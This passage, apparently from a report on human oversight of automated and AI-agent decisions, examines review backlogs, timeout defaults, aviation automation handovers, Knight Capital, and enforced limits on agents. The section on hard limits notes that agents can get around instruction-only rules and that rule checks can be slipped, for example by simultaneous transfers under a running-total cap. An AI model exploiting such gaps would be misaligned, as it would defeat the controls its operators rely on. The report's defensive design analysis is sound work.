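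Designers would be partly right to reply that Green is describing badly built approval steps, and that detection rates rise when the step is built well. Students who learned about automation bias did catch more errors, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and none of Skitka's other remedies did better. Combining several remedies might work much better, but an organisation can't assume so without measuring the result in its own queue.

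Green similarly proposes that agencies produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. Planted errors can supply that evidence. If the airline's clerks caught only 13.6% of errors even after a redesign, reviewing a refund would pay for itself only above about $1,840. Below that amount, the airline should use a different control and stop telling passengers that a person checked their case.

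### When cases arrive faster than people can review them

Suppose an airline has ten reviewers who spend three minutes on each case, so together they clear 200 an hour. On an ordinary day its software makes 4,000 decisions an hour and refers 4% of them, or 160, to the reviewers. Then a storm closes an airport. The software now makes 12,000 decisions an hour, and because many of them are unusual it refers 15%, or 1,800. After three hours, 4,800 cases are waiting.

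After the storm, the backlog will take five days to clear, even with all ten reviewers working around the clock. Referrals will have fallen back to 160 an hour, which leaves the team capacity to clear only 40 old cases an hour. If no new cases came in, clearing the backlog would take one day.

The obvious responses don't go far enough. Keeping up with the storm would take 90 reviewers, most of whom would have nothing to do on other days. Doubling the team to 20 would still leave 4,200 cases waiting after three hours. Ten people could keep up only by spending 20 seconds on each case, which would make their approval a formality. Even if the airline cut the referral rate back to 4%, the higher volume would still produce 480 cases an hour, more than twice what the current team can clear.

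#### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had adopted these confirmations out of caution when its service was small. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests created a backlog.

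Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that the first signals failed around noon, but that its cars had no notable difficulty until about 5 p.m., when requests began to far exceed their usual number. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The company notes that ordinary congestion caused some of those stops, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

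The stopped cars delayed people who had nothing to do with Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars moved also had to wait. They called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of that time on hold, including much of one 53-minute call. The agency admits that its records can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout.

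Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the problem during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, because each request was reasonable for a single car at a single junction, but the blackout made hundreds of cars send requests at once.

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer repeat questions to remote staff. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and the cars there get that information directly. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director says the cars no longer need to contact remote staff about dark signals during a regional outage.

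Similarly, if 1,200 of the airline's 1,800 hourly referrals are about whether passengers booked through the closed airport may change flights without a fee, a manager could answer that question once for all of them. The manager would have examined the one question those cases share, whereas Cigna's doctors, who also signed off on cases in batches, never saw how their patients differed. A wrong answer would still produce 1,200 errors an hour, so the question deserves a second opinion and far more than three minutes. The remaining 600 cases an hour would still be three times what the reviewers can handle.

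#### Southwest's crews

In December 2022 a winter storm left Southwest Airlines' crews and aircraft in the wrong cities. Its scheduling software couldn't match them up again quickly enough, so staff reassigned crews by hand and by telephone. The airline said staff would come close to a workable plan, and then another cancellation would undo it. Southwest cancelled about 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, and the US Department of Transportation later imposed a $140 million penalty.

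The schedulers were worse off than the reviewers in the example, because waiting made their cases harder as well as more numerous. A plan for a crew in Denver is useless once the crew has run out of legal working hours. Southwest recovered only after it cut its schedule to about a third of normal for several days. Waymo also had to stop taking passengers before it could clear its cars from the streets.

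An organisation should therefore decide beforehand at what queue length it will stop taking on new work, and who can order the stop. AWS advises monitoring the number of waiting approvals, and Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. In the airline example, an alert at 100 waiting cases, or half an hour's work, would sound within four minutes of the surge. If the airline took 55 minutes to react, as Waymo did, nearly 1,500 cases would be waiting.

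Reviewers should take the cases with the nearest deadlines first, giving priority to anyone whose health is at risk. First come, first served works poorly when some flights leave in an hour and others leave tomorrow. The software should also remove cases that events have already settled.

### When nobody answers

Some requests will still go unanswered. AWS warns against approval steps with no time limit, because an unanswered request would stall the agent indefinitely. When the time runs out, the software can hold the decision, cancel it, or proceed within tighter limits.

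| Default | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold and keep waiting | A large payment to a new bank account | A car stopped in front of an ambulance |
| Cancel the action | Deleting a database | A rebooking that has already given up the old seat |
| Proceed within tighter limits | Reserving a seat on a later flight while keeping the original one | Any action that has no smaller or reversible version |

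Software usually holds while it waits for approval. This is neutral only if the decision can wait. One Waymo car pausing at a junction for ten seconds does no harm, but the same default across a fleet helped to block streets during an emergency. A company that tests its default on one case at a time won't notice this problem.

Cancelling a task works best before anything has begun. Claude Code ends a run when its automated check keeps blocking its actions and no user is present to ask. This is sensible for a coding task that someone can restart later. For a task with several steps, the designer has to put the approval before the first step that can't be undone, or cancelling will leave the customer with a half-finished task.

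Proceeding within tighter limits is often the best choice when delay does harm, but it takes the most preparation because somebody has to design and test the more limited actions in advance. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, which was a smaller action than crossing the junction and much better than waiting in it. An airline could give a stranded passenger a hotel room at once and leave her compensation claim for later.

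Silence should never count as approval of the original decision, because the software could then act unless someone objected in time. Where the law reserves a decision for a person, such as suspending a driver's account in the EU, the software may not proceed on its own, and the driver keeps working until someone decides.

The default also affects how many reviewers a company will pay for. If an unreviewed refusal simply stands, the airline saves money whenever its queue is too long. If it must instead pay any refund under $100 that nobody has reviewed within a week, it has good reason to hire another clerk, because reviewing a $60 claim costs about $5, while paying one that the software would have refused costs $60. Fraudsters would learn to file claims during storms, so the rule needs a cap per customer and an exception for suspicious accounts.

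San Francisco has asked regulators to make driverless-car companies test their emergency plans with the city in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road. An airline can run a cheaper test by replaying the approval requests from a past storm on a copy of its system, with no reviewers on duty, and watching what the software does when each request times out.

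## What aviation accidents and automatic rescues show

Unlike the airline's reviewers, who have too much to do in a storm, a person who serves as a backup often has too little to do. Software runs the process alone for months, and when it fails, that person must take over within seconds or minutes. Aviation has a long record of such handovers, and a shorter record of software taking control from a person because there is no time to ask.

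### People as the backup

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people tend to make poor backups in automated plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. The remaining work is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and a person who only watches gradually gets worse at taking over.

Part of the problem is that operators lose practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After monitoring for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Emergencies rarely leave time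 for that, and they usually require more skill than normal operation.

Telling the operator to watch more closely doesn't solve this. Even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

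Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the fewest chances to learn on the job. A failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response. She concludes that people should not build a process if they cannot make this response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

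Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested it by giving people an expert system to help with a navigation task and then making the system fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Their understanding depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system worked. The most likely explanation was that they had shifted from working things out to passively receiving answers.

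The study used a laboratory task, so it can't show how much slower a refund clerk would be when her software stops. But an airline could cheaply follow the advice by having each clerk work out a few refunds a day without the software. This would keep the clerks in practice and give the airline independent answers to compare with the software's.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were in charge. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the next four and a half minutes from the flight recorders. Searchers raised the recorders from the seabed almost two years later.

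| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The displayed speeds begin to fail, and the flight computers switch to a mode without stall protection | The copilot on the right takes control and soon raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | It is climbing | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again | The copilot on the left has noticed the climb and asked for a descent |
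| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts, and sounds for 54 seconds | The copilot on the right applies full thrust and keeps the nose up |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | It is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | It hits the sea | |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilot has to lower the nose, which student pilots learn early in their training. Neither copilot mentioned a stall.

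The pilots knew that the autopilot had disconnected, but not why. The screens showed no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. They listed several other faults and a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilot to fear that he was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The bars that guide a pilot's steering vanished and came back, at times indicating that the nose should go up. The copilot on the left also switched his colleague's display to another source of speed data, probably to help. This kept a wrong speed on the display for longer, because the original source was about to recover.

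The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that trigger the warning, so it stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the warning stopped. A pilot judging his actions by the warning would have concluded that he should raise the nose, when he needed to lower it to recover from the stall.

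At first, the pilot had to do very little. The investigators simulated roughly the first 50 seconds and found that if he had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed only slightly. Someone who has to take over suddenly probably needs a safe way to hold things steady before trying to diagnose the problem. A pilot can set a known combination of pitch and thrust, and a clerk whose refund software has failed might stop outgoing refusals and leave everything else as it is.

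Other crews have coped with sudden handovers like this one. The BEA studied 13 other cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all 13, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. These were fairly short events for which records happened to be available, so they don't give a success rate. We also can't isolate the effect of surprise in the crash, because poor training and confusing displays were present too.

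None of those 13 crews appears to have used the official procedure for unreliable airspeed. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had treated the risk as under control because the procedure existed, and hadn't noticed that crews weren't following it. Both copilots on flight 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but with different symptoms, and neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Similarly, a contingency plan for staff to process claims manually is only a control if they have recently done so under realistic conditions.

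The other crews also tended to disbelieve the stall warning. The investigators cite research finding that people may ignore alarms that are rare, harsh and unreliable, especially when they are busy and what they see contradicts the alarm. Adding an alarm to an office system may therefore do little good if most of the system's past alerts were false.

French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were to blame for the crash. A Paris court acquitted both companies in 2023, finding some "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeal court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the judges held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000,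 the maximum. The court called the accident a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by acting sooner on known risks, including icing and inadequate pilot training, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. Airbus (2026) has said it will appeal to France's highest court, so the conviction isn't final. If it stands, it will be a warning to companies that rely on a person as the backup without preparing them for the job.

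### Überlingen

While the crew of flight 447 had too little guidance, a crew over southern Germany received two clear but contradictory orders on 1 July 2002. Their Russian passenger jet, a Tupolev Tu-154, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 with two pilots was approaching at the same altitude.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate by radio and issue orders, called resolution advisories, for one crew to climb and the other to descend. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), the Tupolev's crew received two conflicting instructions within seconds. Their TCAS advisory was to climb, but a Swiss air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller. The DHL crew also descended, following their own advisory.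 The aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board both planes.

The controller's instruction would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but he didn't know that TCAS had ordered it to descend. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the German investigators' conclusion that the aircraft wouldn't have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The investigators also criticised the rules. The TCAS guide for pilots described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the international rules differently.

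A near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft in 2001 had been a warning. Eleven days after Überlingen, the Japanese investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to settle whether pilots should follow a resolution advisory or a controller's instruction when the two conflict. Since November 2003, ICAO's rules have given the resolution advisory precedence.

Giving precedence to either TCAS or the controller would have removed the contradiction, if every crew followed the same rule. TCAS is the better choice in the last few seconds because it gives both aircraft compatible orders, while a controller may be speaking to only one of them. The controller keeps his authority the rest of the time because he can see wider traffic that TCAS doesn't cover.

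The rule alone hasn't been enough to make every crew follow its advisory. On 10 June 2011, more than seven years after the rule changed, a Germanwings Airbus and another aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. A forum user, Squawk7777 (2013), posted the findings of the Swiss investigation, which blamed an air traffic control clearance for bringing the aircraft close together. One crew followed its advisory at first, then went back to the controller's instructions.

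Airbus lets the autopilot fly the avoidance manoeuvre on some of its aircraft. The crew watch and can disconnect it, so this is management by exception. A startled pilot therefore no longer has to choose between conflicting instructions and then fly an unfamiliar manoeuvre accurately by hand.

An airline can create the same contradiction in its customer service. Suppose a clerk tells a stranded passenger to wait while he finds her a better connection, but the app displays a warning that she'll lose her seat unless she accepts a new flight within ten minutes. She can't tell which to believe. The airline could have the software suspend the deadline as soon as a clerk opens her booking, and show him what the app has offered her. It makes sense for the clerk's instruction to prevail here, because he has time to look at the whole case.

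### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground in a working aircraft because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. The US Air Force estimates that this causes 75% of F-16 deaths and 26% of F-16 losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A warning may not prevent these crashes, because a distracted pilot can miss it and an unconscious pilot can't respond to it.

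The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can steer an aircraft away from the ground without pilot input. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it starts a recovery "at the last instant", rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up, then returns control to the pilot at a safe altitude. The pilot can override it.

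Its designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent the crash. Preventing the crash came last because fighter pilots fly low and fast on purpose. If the system often interfered, they would switch it off or stop trusting it, and it would not prevent any crashes.

Waiting until the last instant helps to satisfy the second requirement. Ten seconds before a crash, a diving pilot may well be about to pull up. If he still hasn't at the last moment when a recovery can succeed, he almost certainly won't pull up in time. In the refund formula, waiting makes it nearly certain that an intervention is needed, and an unnecessary one usually causes only a brief climb. The software also has to be very reliable, because once it has waited that long, nobody can step in if it fails.

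AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Both figures come from the organisation that developed the system, and the count of rescues leaves out any needless interventions. Some individual cases are hard to dispute, though. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and survived because the system rolled his F-16 upright.

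The record took a long time to build. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research, and flight tests on an F-16 that began in 2009, five years before AFRL's count begins. The task is also unusually simple, because the ground doesn't move and the right response is nearly always to climb. In Warrior Maven's *AF collision avoidance saves fighter pilots*, an Air Force official calls preventing collisions between two fighters much more complicated, because both aircraft are manoeuvring in three dimensions.

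### Garmin Autoland

Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, takes over a small aircraft when its pilot can't fly. It chooses an airport, flies there and lands. Its first confirmed use in an emergency was on 20 December 2025, aboard a twin-engined King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers.

A King Air B200 rapidly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet, according to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025). The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Garmin Autoland engaged automatically once the cabin air became too thin to be safe, and later landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Nobody was hurt, and the aircraft returned to service the next day, according to FLYING.

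Neither pilot was incapacitated. Despite its title, AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports the operator's account that the software engaged by itself and the pilots then deliberately left it in control. The operator called this "conservative judgment".

It was reasonable for the software to act before asking, because lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement before she notices anything wrong. Her answer to "are you all right?" would be weak evidence of her condition. The handover was much easier than the one on flight 447. The software took over a working aircraft with working instruments, and the pilots had time to watch it and decide whether to intervene. This single flight shows that the system can work in a real emergency. It doesn't show that the system saved anyone's life, because both pilots were conscious and could probably have landed by themselves.

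### When software may act without consent

Auto GCAS and Autoland have final authority only in the sense that they act without waiting for a person to agree. Both do so under similar conditions: the task is narrow, the software acts late or on a clear sign that the pilot may be unable to act, false alarms are rare enough that pilots leave it switched on, the action ends in a safe state, and the pilot can override it. The best-known example of what can happen when such conditions are not met is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

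These conditions are also a useful test for office software. The table applies them to two decisions an airline or insurer might want to automate.

| Condition | Auto GCAS | Reserving a seat overnight for a stranded passenger | Refusing an insurance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Climb away from the ground | Hold one seat on a suitable flight | Judge the facts, the policy and the claimant's honesty |
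| Late trigger | The last instant at which recovery works | Just before the seats run out | None, since a refusal can nearly always wait |
| Few false alarms | An explicit design requirement | Measurable from how many passengers use the seats | Hard to measure, because few wrong refusals come to light |
| Safe end state | Safe altitude, with the pilot back in control | She has a new seat and keeps her other options | None, since the claimant goes without the money |
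| Override | Immediate | She can release the seat in the app | An appeal, which may take weeks |

The seat reservation does fairly well. Suppose twelve seats remain on the next morning's first flight and other customers take one every two minutes, so the seats will be gone in 24 minutes. The airline could message the passenger now and have the software reserve a seat after 20 minutes if she hasn't replied. By then her silence is some evidence that she is asleep or has no signal, and she could lose the seat if the software waits longer. But the airline needs a wider safety margin than an F-16 avoiding a fixed hillside, because one family could book the last few seats at any moment.

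False alarms also affect other people. Pulling an F-16 away from the ground takes nothing from another pilot, but a seat held for one passenger is unavailable to anyone else. If the software reserves 40 seats overnight and only 25 passengers use them, 15 other travelers may have spent another night at the airport. The airline should limit how many seats the software can hold this way and release unused ones early enough for someone else to take them.

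That makes the override harder to design. A pilot who regains consciousness gets her aircraft back at once, but a sleeping passenger can't accept or decline a seat until she wakes. If the hold on a 6 a.m. flight expires at 4, while she is still asleep, the reservation is useless to her. A later flight might serve her better, even if the software could find an earlier one.

Automatically refusing an insurance claim does not meet most of the conditions. It also lacks the reason aviation accepted automatic action, which is that an F-16 pilot may die if the aircraft waits for his consent. If an insurer's software waits a day for a person to review a refusal, the claimant is usually no worse off than if it had refused her at once, and she may get paid.

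Some claims decisions are urgent, though. A traveller in a foreign hospital at night may need her insurer to guarantee a deposit before the hospital will treat her. If no one at the insurer has answered by the hospital's deadline, the software could issue a guarantee up to a fixed limit. The insurer would lose at most that amount if the claim turned out to be invalid. An automatic refusal would be just as fast, but a person should make that decision because a mistake could leave the traveller without treatment.

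## Controls for decisions made without prior approval

A hard limit is a bound that the decision-making software cannot exceed because something outside the software enforces it. For example, an insurer might let software guarantee a hospital deposit up to a fixed amount. If the software misreads the policy, the insurer loses no more than that amount. Because a hard limit acts only before a decision takes effect, an organisation that gives up sign-off also needs a way to stop the software while it runs, and a way to find and reverse the mistakes that get through.

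### Hard limits

An agent can ignore or get around a rule that exists only in its written instructions, as Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* explains. Separate software between the agent and the systems it acts on should therefore enforce the limits. When the agent proposes a payment, this software checks it against the rules and lets it through only if they allow it. Amazon gives the example of a rule that blocks every refund above $1,000.

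Rules about combinations of actions, such as one that keeps an infant on the same flight as her parents, are harder to write. Amazon's Matt Garman used that example in December 2026 to introduce AWS Greenlight, a service for writing and enforcing rules on agents. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how it works. Greenlight starts by denying the agent every tool and network destination, and staff decide which to allow. A language model then drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and records of past actions. Greenlight uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules, to check for conflicting rules and for routes to anything the agent shouldn't reach. Staff can see which past actions a rule would have blocked before they accept it.

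Under this arrangement, people approve rules instead of individual decisions. A careless approval does much more harm when it is for a rule than for a single decision, because the rule applies to every case.

Garman's argument for the service was arithmetical. As Goldstuck reports it, an agent that is right 99.9% of the time sounds good until it has to take 1,000 steps in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

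0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. Few office tasks have 1,000 steps, and errors often come in clusters, which leaves more of the runs free of them. A rebooking with ten steps would succeed about 99% of the time. But an airline makes a lot of rebookings. In an interview with Computertrends, an AWS executive named Bice took the case of 100,000 changes a day, of which a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 passengers.

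Rule checks stop an agent's error from taking effect if the error breaks a rule. The agent then has to try something else or pass the case to a person. The checks don't make the agent's individual steps any more reliable. How many of the 1,000 passengers they would help depends on how many of the errors break a written rule. Greenlight is still in preview and Delta only plans to use it, so it is too early to know.

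### What rule-checking misses

ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* reports AWS's claim that the logic makes it impossible for an agent to break a specified rule. But Bice told Computertrends that the proof covers only the rules and the system that the organisation has modelled, and that people have to resolve the conflict when the legal and finance teams want incompatible rules.

An automated check can approve a bad decision if its rules are incomplete. Suppose an airline requires its booking agent to put everyone in a family on the same flight. The agent could follow that rule and still seat an infant six rows behind her parents. The airline can add a rule about adjacent seats, but the next family's itinerary may connect through a country that one parent has no visa to enter. The check will approve that itinerary unless someone has also written a rule about visas.

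Even a complete rule can lead to a wrong decision when the input is false. If two parents travelling with two children book separately, the reservation system may hold two bookings, each with one adult and one child. The software can keep each booking together, satisfy every rule and still split the family. The airline needs a second source of information for such cases. The easiest to consult is often the passenger, whom it can ask whether she is travelling with anyone on another booking.

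A checker that blocks bad actions also doesn't ensure that the software takes a good one. Bice's own example of a rule for an airline agent was that it must never leave a passenger stranded, but a checker could block every unsuitable rebooking in a storm and leave the passenger without a flight. The same-flight rule would do this to the family when no flight has four free seats, although the parents might be happy to take one child each on two flights. The software should offer them that choice, and a timer should send any passenger who still has no seat after an hour or so to a clerk.

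### Limits on a series of actions

Many rule-checkers check one request at a time, so they can block a $1,000 refund but not fifty refunds of $60 to the same account. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a language whose rules can also depend on what the agent has already done. With Dogwood, a company can cap a running total, count how often an action occurs, or require an approval before an action.

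AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for the commercial version, includes a rule that permits a sale of shares only if a sale of the same number of shares of the same stock was approved within the previous hour. If the rule required only some recent approval, an agent could use permission to sell ten shares to sell ten thousand.

Caps on running totals are easy to get wrong. InfoQ retells AWS's example of an agent with a $5,000 cap on total transfers that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, it allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none has completed yet. If it adds up requests instead, it blocks the third.

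The documentation also warns that these totals cover a single session and reset when a new one starts. An airline whose agent opened a session for each customer chat could therefore pay all fifty of the $60 refunds without reaching its limit. To enforce the limit across chats, it would have to keep one running total in the payment system. AWS's tools for mathematical analysis also don't work on rules that use these totals, so for now a company can limit a series of actions but can't prove as much about the series as it can about single actions.

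AWS lets a company run these rules in a mode that only records what they would have blocked, which is a sensible way to start. Once the rules are in force, if the checker keeps blocking refunds that a clerk then pays, the limit is too tight. A cluster of claims between $195 and $200 suggests that people have learned where the limit is. If the checker blocks nothing for a year, the agent may have behaved well, or the checker may not be connected properly. The airline can find out by sending a forbidden request from a test account.

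### Knight Capital

Hard limits on each action are little use if the software repeats a small, permitted action too many times. The American broker Knight Capital nearly went out of business this way on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

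Knight had updated the program that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers it ran on. That server still held an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new version of the program reused the setting that had once switched that function on. A counter used to stop the function when it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

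When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion worth of other shares. It lost over $460 million, which according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) nearly bankrupted it.

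Knight's staff had several chances to notice the fault. Before the market opened, the system sent them 97 e-mails that named the faulty function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, which the position would have passed within a second if it had grown evenly. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Engineers then tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused those servers to run the old function too.

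At 1,500 trades a second, an automatic stop would have helped where human sign-off would not. Knight already had such a stop for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required such a stop. Under the rule, a broker must have controls that prevent orders from exceeding preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the whole firm. The controls must also block orders that have the wrong price or size or that look like duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, the first under the rule.

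Knight had assessed itself against the rule a year earlier and concluded that it complied. Its staff had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, without asking what would happen if the program that sent the orders went wrong. In October 2011, another system traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but its staff still didn't ask what would happen if the order-sending program went wrong.

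### Designing an automatic shut-off

The SEC observed that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with the orders entering it. Such a comparison is easy to make and works even when nobody knows what the fault is. An airline could stop its refund software whenever refunds on a ticket exceed the fare, or whenever the number of payments exceeds the number of requests. These checks are more reliable during a storm than a cap on total daily refunds, because a storm may legitimately triple that total.

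An automatic shut-off triggered only by the amount of money paid out will never catch wrongful refusals, because a refusal costs the airline nothing. The software should also stop if its refusal rate rises sharply, for example from its usual 20% of requests to 60%.

The shut-off also needs enough time to work. If the airline checks its totals every five minutes, software with a faulty rule could send thousands of payments between checks. A rate limit of 20 payments a minute, at an average of $100 each, would hold the loss in that time to $10,000. The airline normally makes 8,000 payments a day, or about six a minute, so the limit allows three times the usual rate. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* recommends similar limits for each user of an agent, because an agent that keeps retrying a failed step will otherwise do so as fast as it can.

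A shut-off procedure has to specify what happens to open requests. For refunds, the software should hold both payments and refusals, because refusing every open request would protect the airline but harm its passengers. Any employee on duty should be able to stop the software without asking permission, and it should stay off until somebody has found the cause. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when its engineers should disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, they spent the 45 minutes looking for the fault.

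Two records show whether a shut-off is likely to work. One is how long the software keeps acting after the trigger in a drill, which should be only seconds. The other is what staff do after a real stop. If they usually restart the software within a minute or raise the limit, either the shut-off is triggering for harmless reasons or staff have got used to ignoring it.

### Notice, undo periods and staff who can reverse a decision

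An automatic shut-off catches sudden, large faults. If software has always made one wrong decision in a hundred, those errors will never trigger it, so people have to find them one at a time after they happen.

The customer is often the only person who can recognise a mistake, so the notice should state the decision, the facts behind it, and how to dispute it. The facts are the most useful part because the customer can check them. A passenger who arrived five hours late can spot the error in "our records show that your flight landed 12 minutes late", but not in "your claim does not meet our conditions".

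An undo period should begin when the person affected can act on the notice. For example, software might move a passenger to a different connecting flight and hold her old seat for two hours. If she is in the air with her phone off for the next three hours, the undo period ends before she sees the notice. The airline could instead hold the old seat until an hour after she lands. Holding the seat longer costs more because nobody else can buy it in the meantime, so this makes sense mainly where the change could do real damage.

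Some customers will take the software's mistakes to the nearest employee. A clerk who can see a mistake but not reverse it can only apologise, as when gate staff are locked out of a rebooking. A reasonable rule is that staff can reverse without approval any decision the software can make without approval. If the software can refuse a $200 refund on its own, for example, a clerk should be able to pay it without asking anyone. The system must then mark the case as settled by a person, or the software may process it again and undo the correction.

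The last control is appeal. Someone who did not defend the original decision should hear the appeal and review both the original evidence and the record the software used. The table lists signs that each of these controls is failing.

| Control | What the data show when it fails |
|---|---|
| Notice | Customers first get in touch after money has left their accounts, or their appeals arrive after the deadline |
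| Undo period | Requests bunch up in the last few minutes and keep arriving after the period ends |
| Staff reversal | Staff send most corrections to a supervisor, or some offices never reverse anything |
| Appeal | Few people appeal, but most of those who do win |

An organisation will see late requests only if it records them. Many systems reject a request that arrives after the deadline and keep no count.

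### Can appeal replace approval?

Replacing prior approval with a right to appeal is attractive because staff spend time only on disputed cases, and the person who appeals may know things that aren't in the file.

Appeals, like reviewers, catch only a share of wrong decisions. Suppose 95% of wrongly refused passengers see the notice, 40% of those appeal, and 80% of those win. Appeals then correct about 30% of wrongful refusals (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.8). That is half of what a careful clerk would catch, and passengers have to do much of the work. If only 10% of those who see the notice appeal, less than 8% of wrongful refusals are corrected.

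#### Michigan

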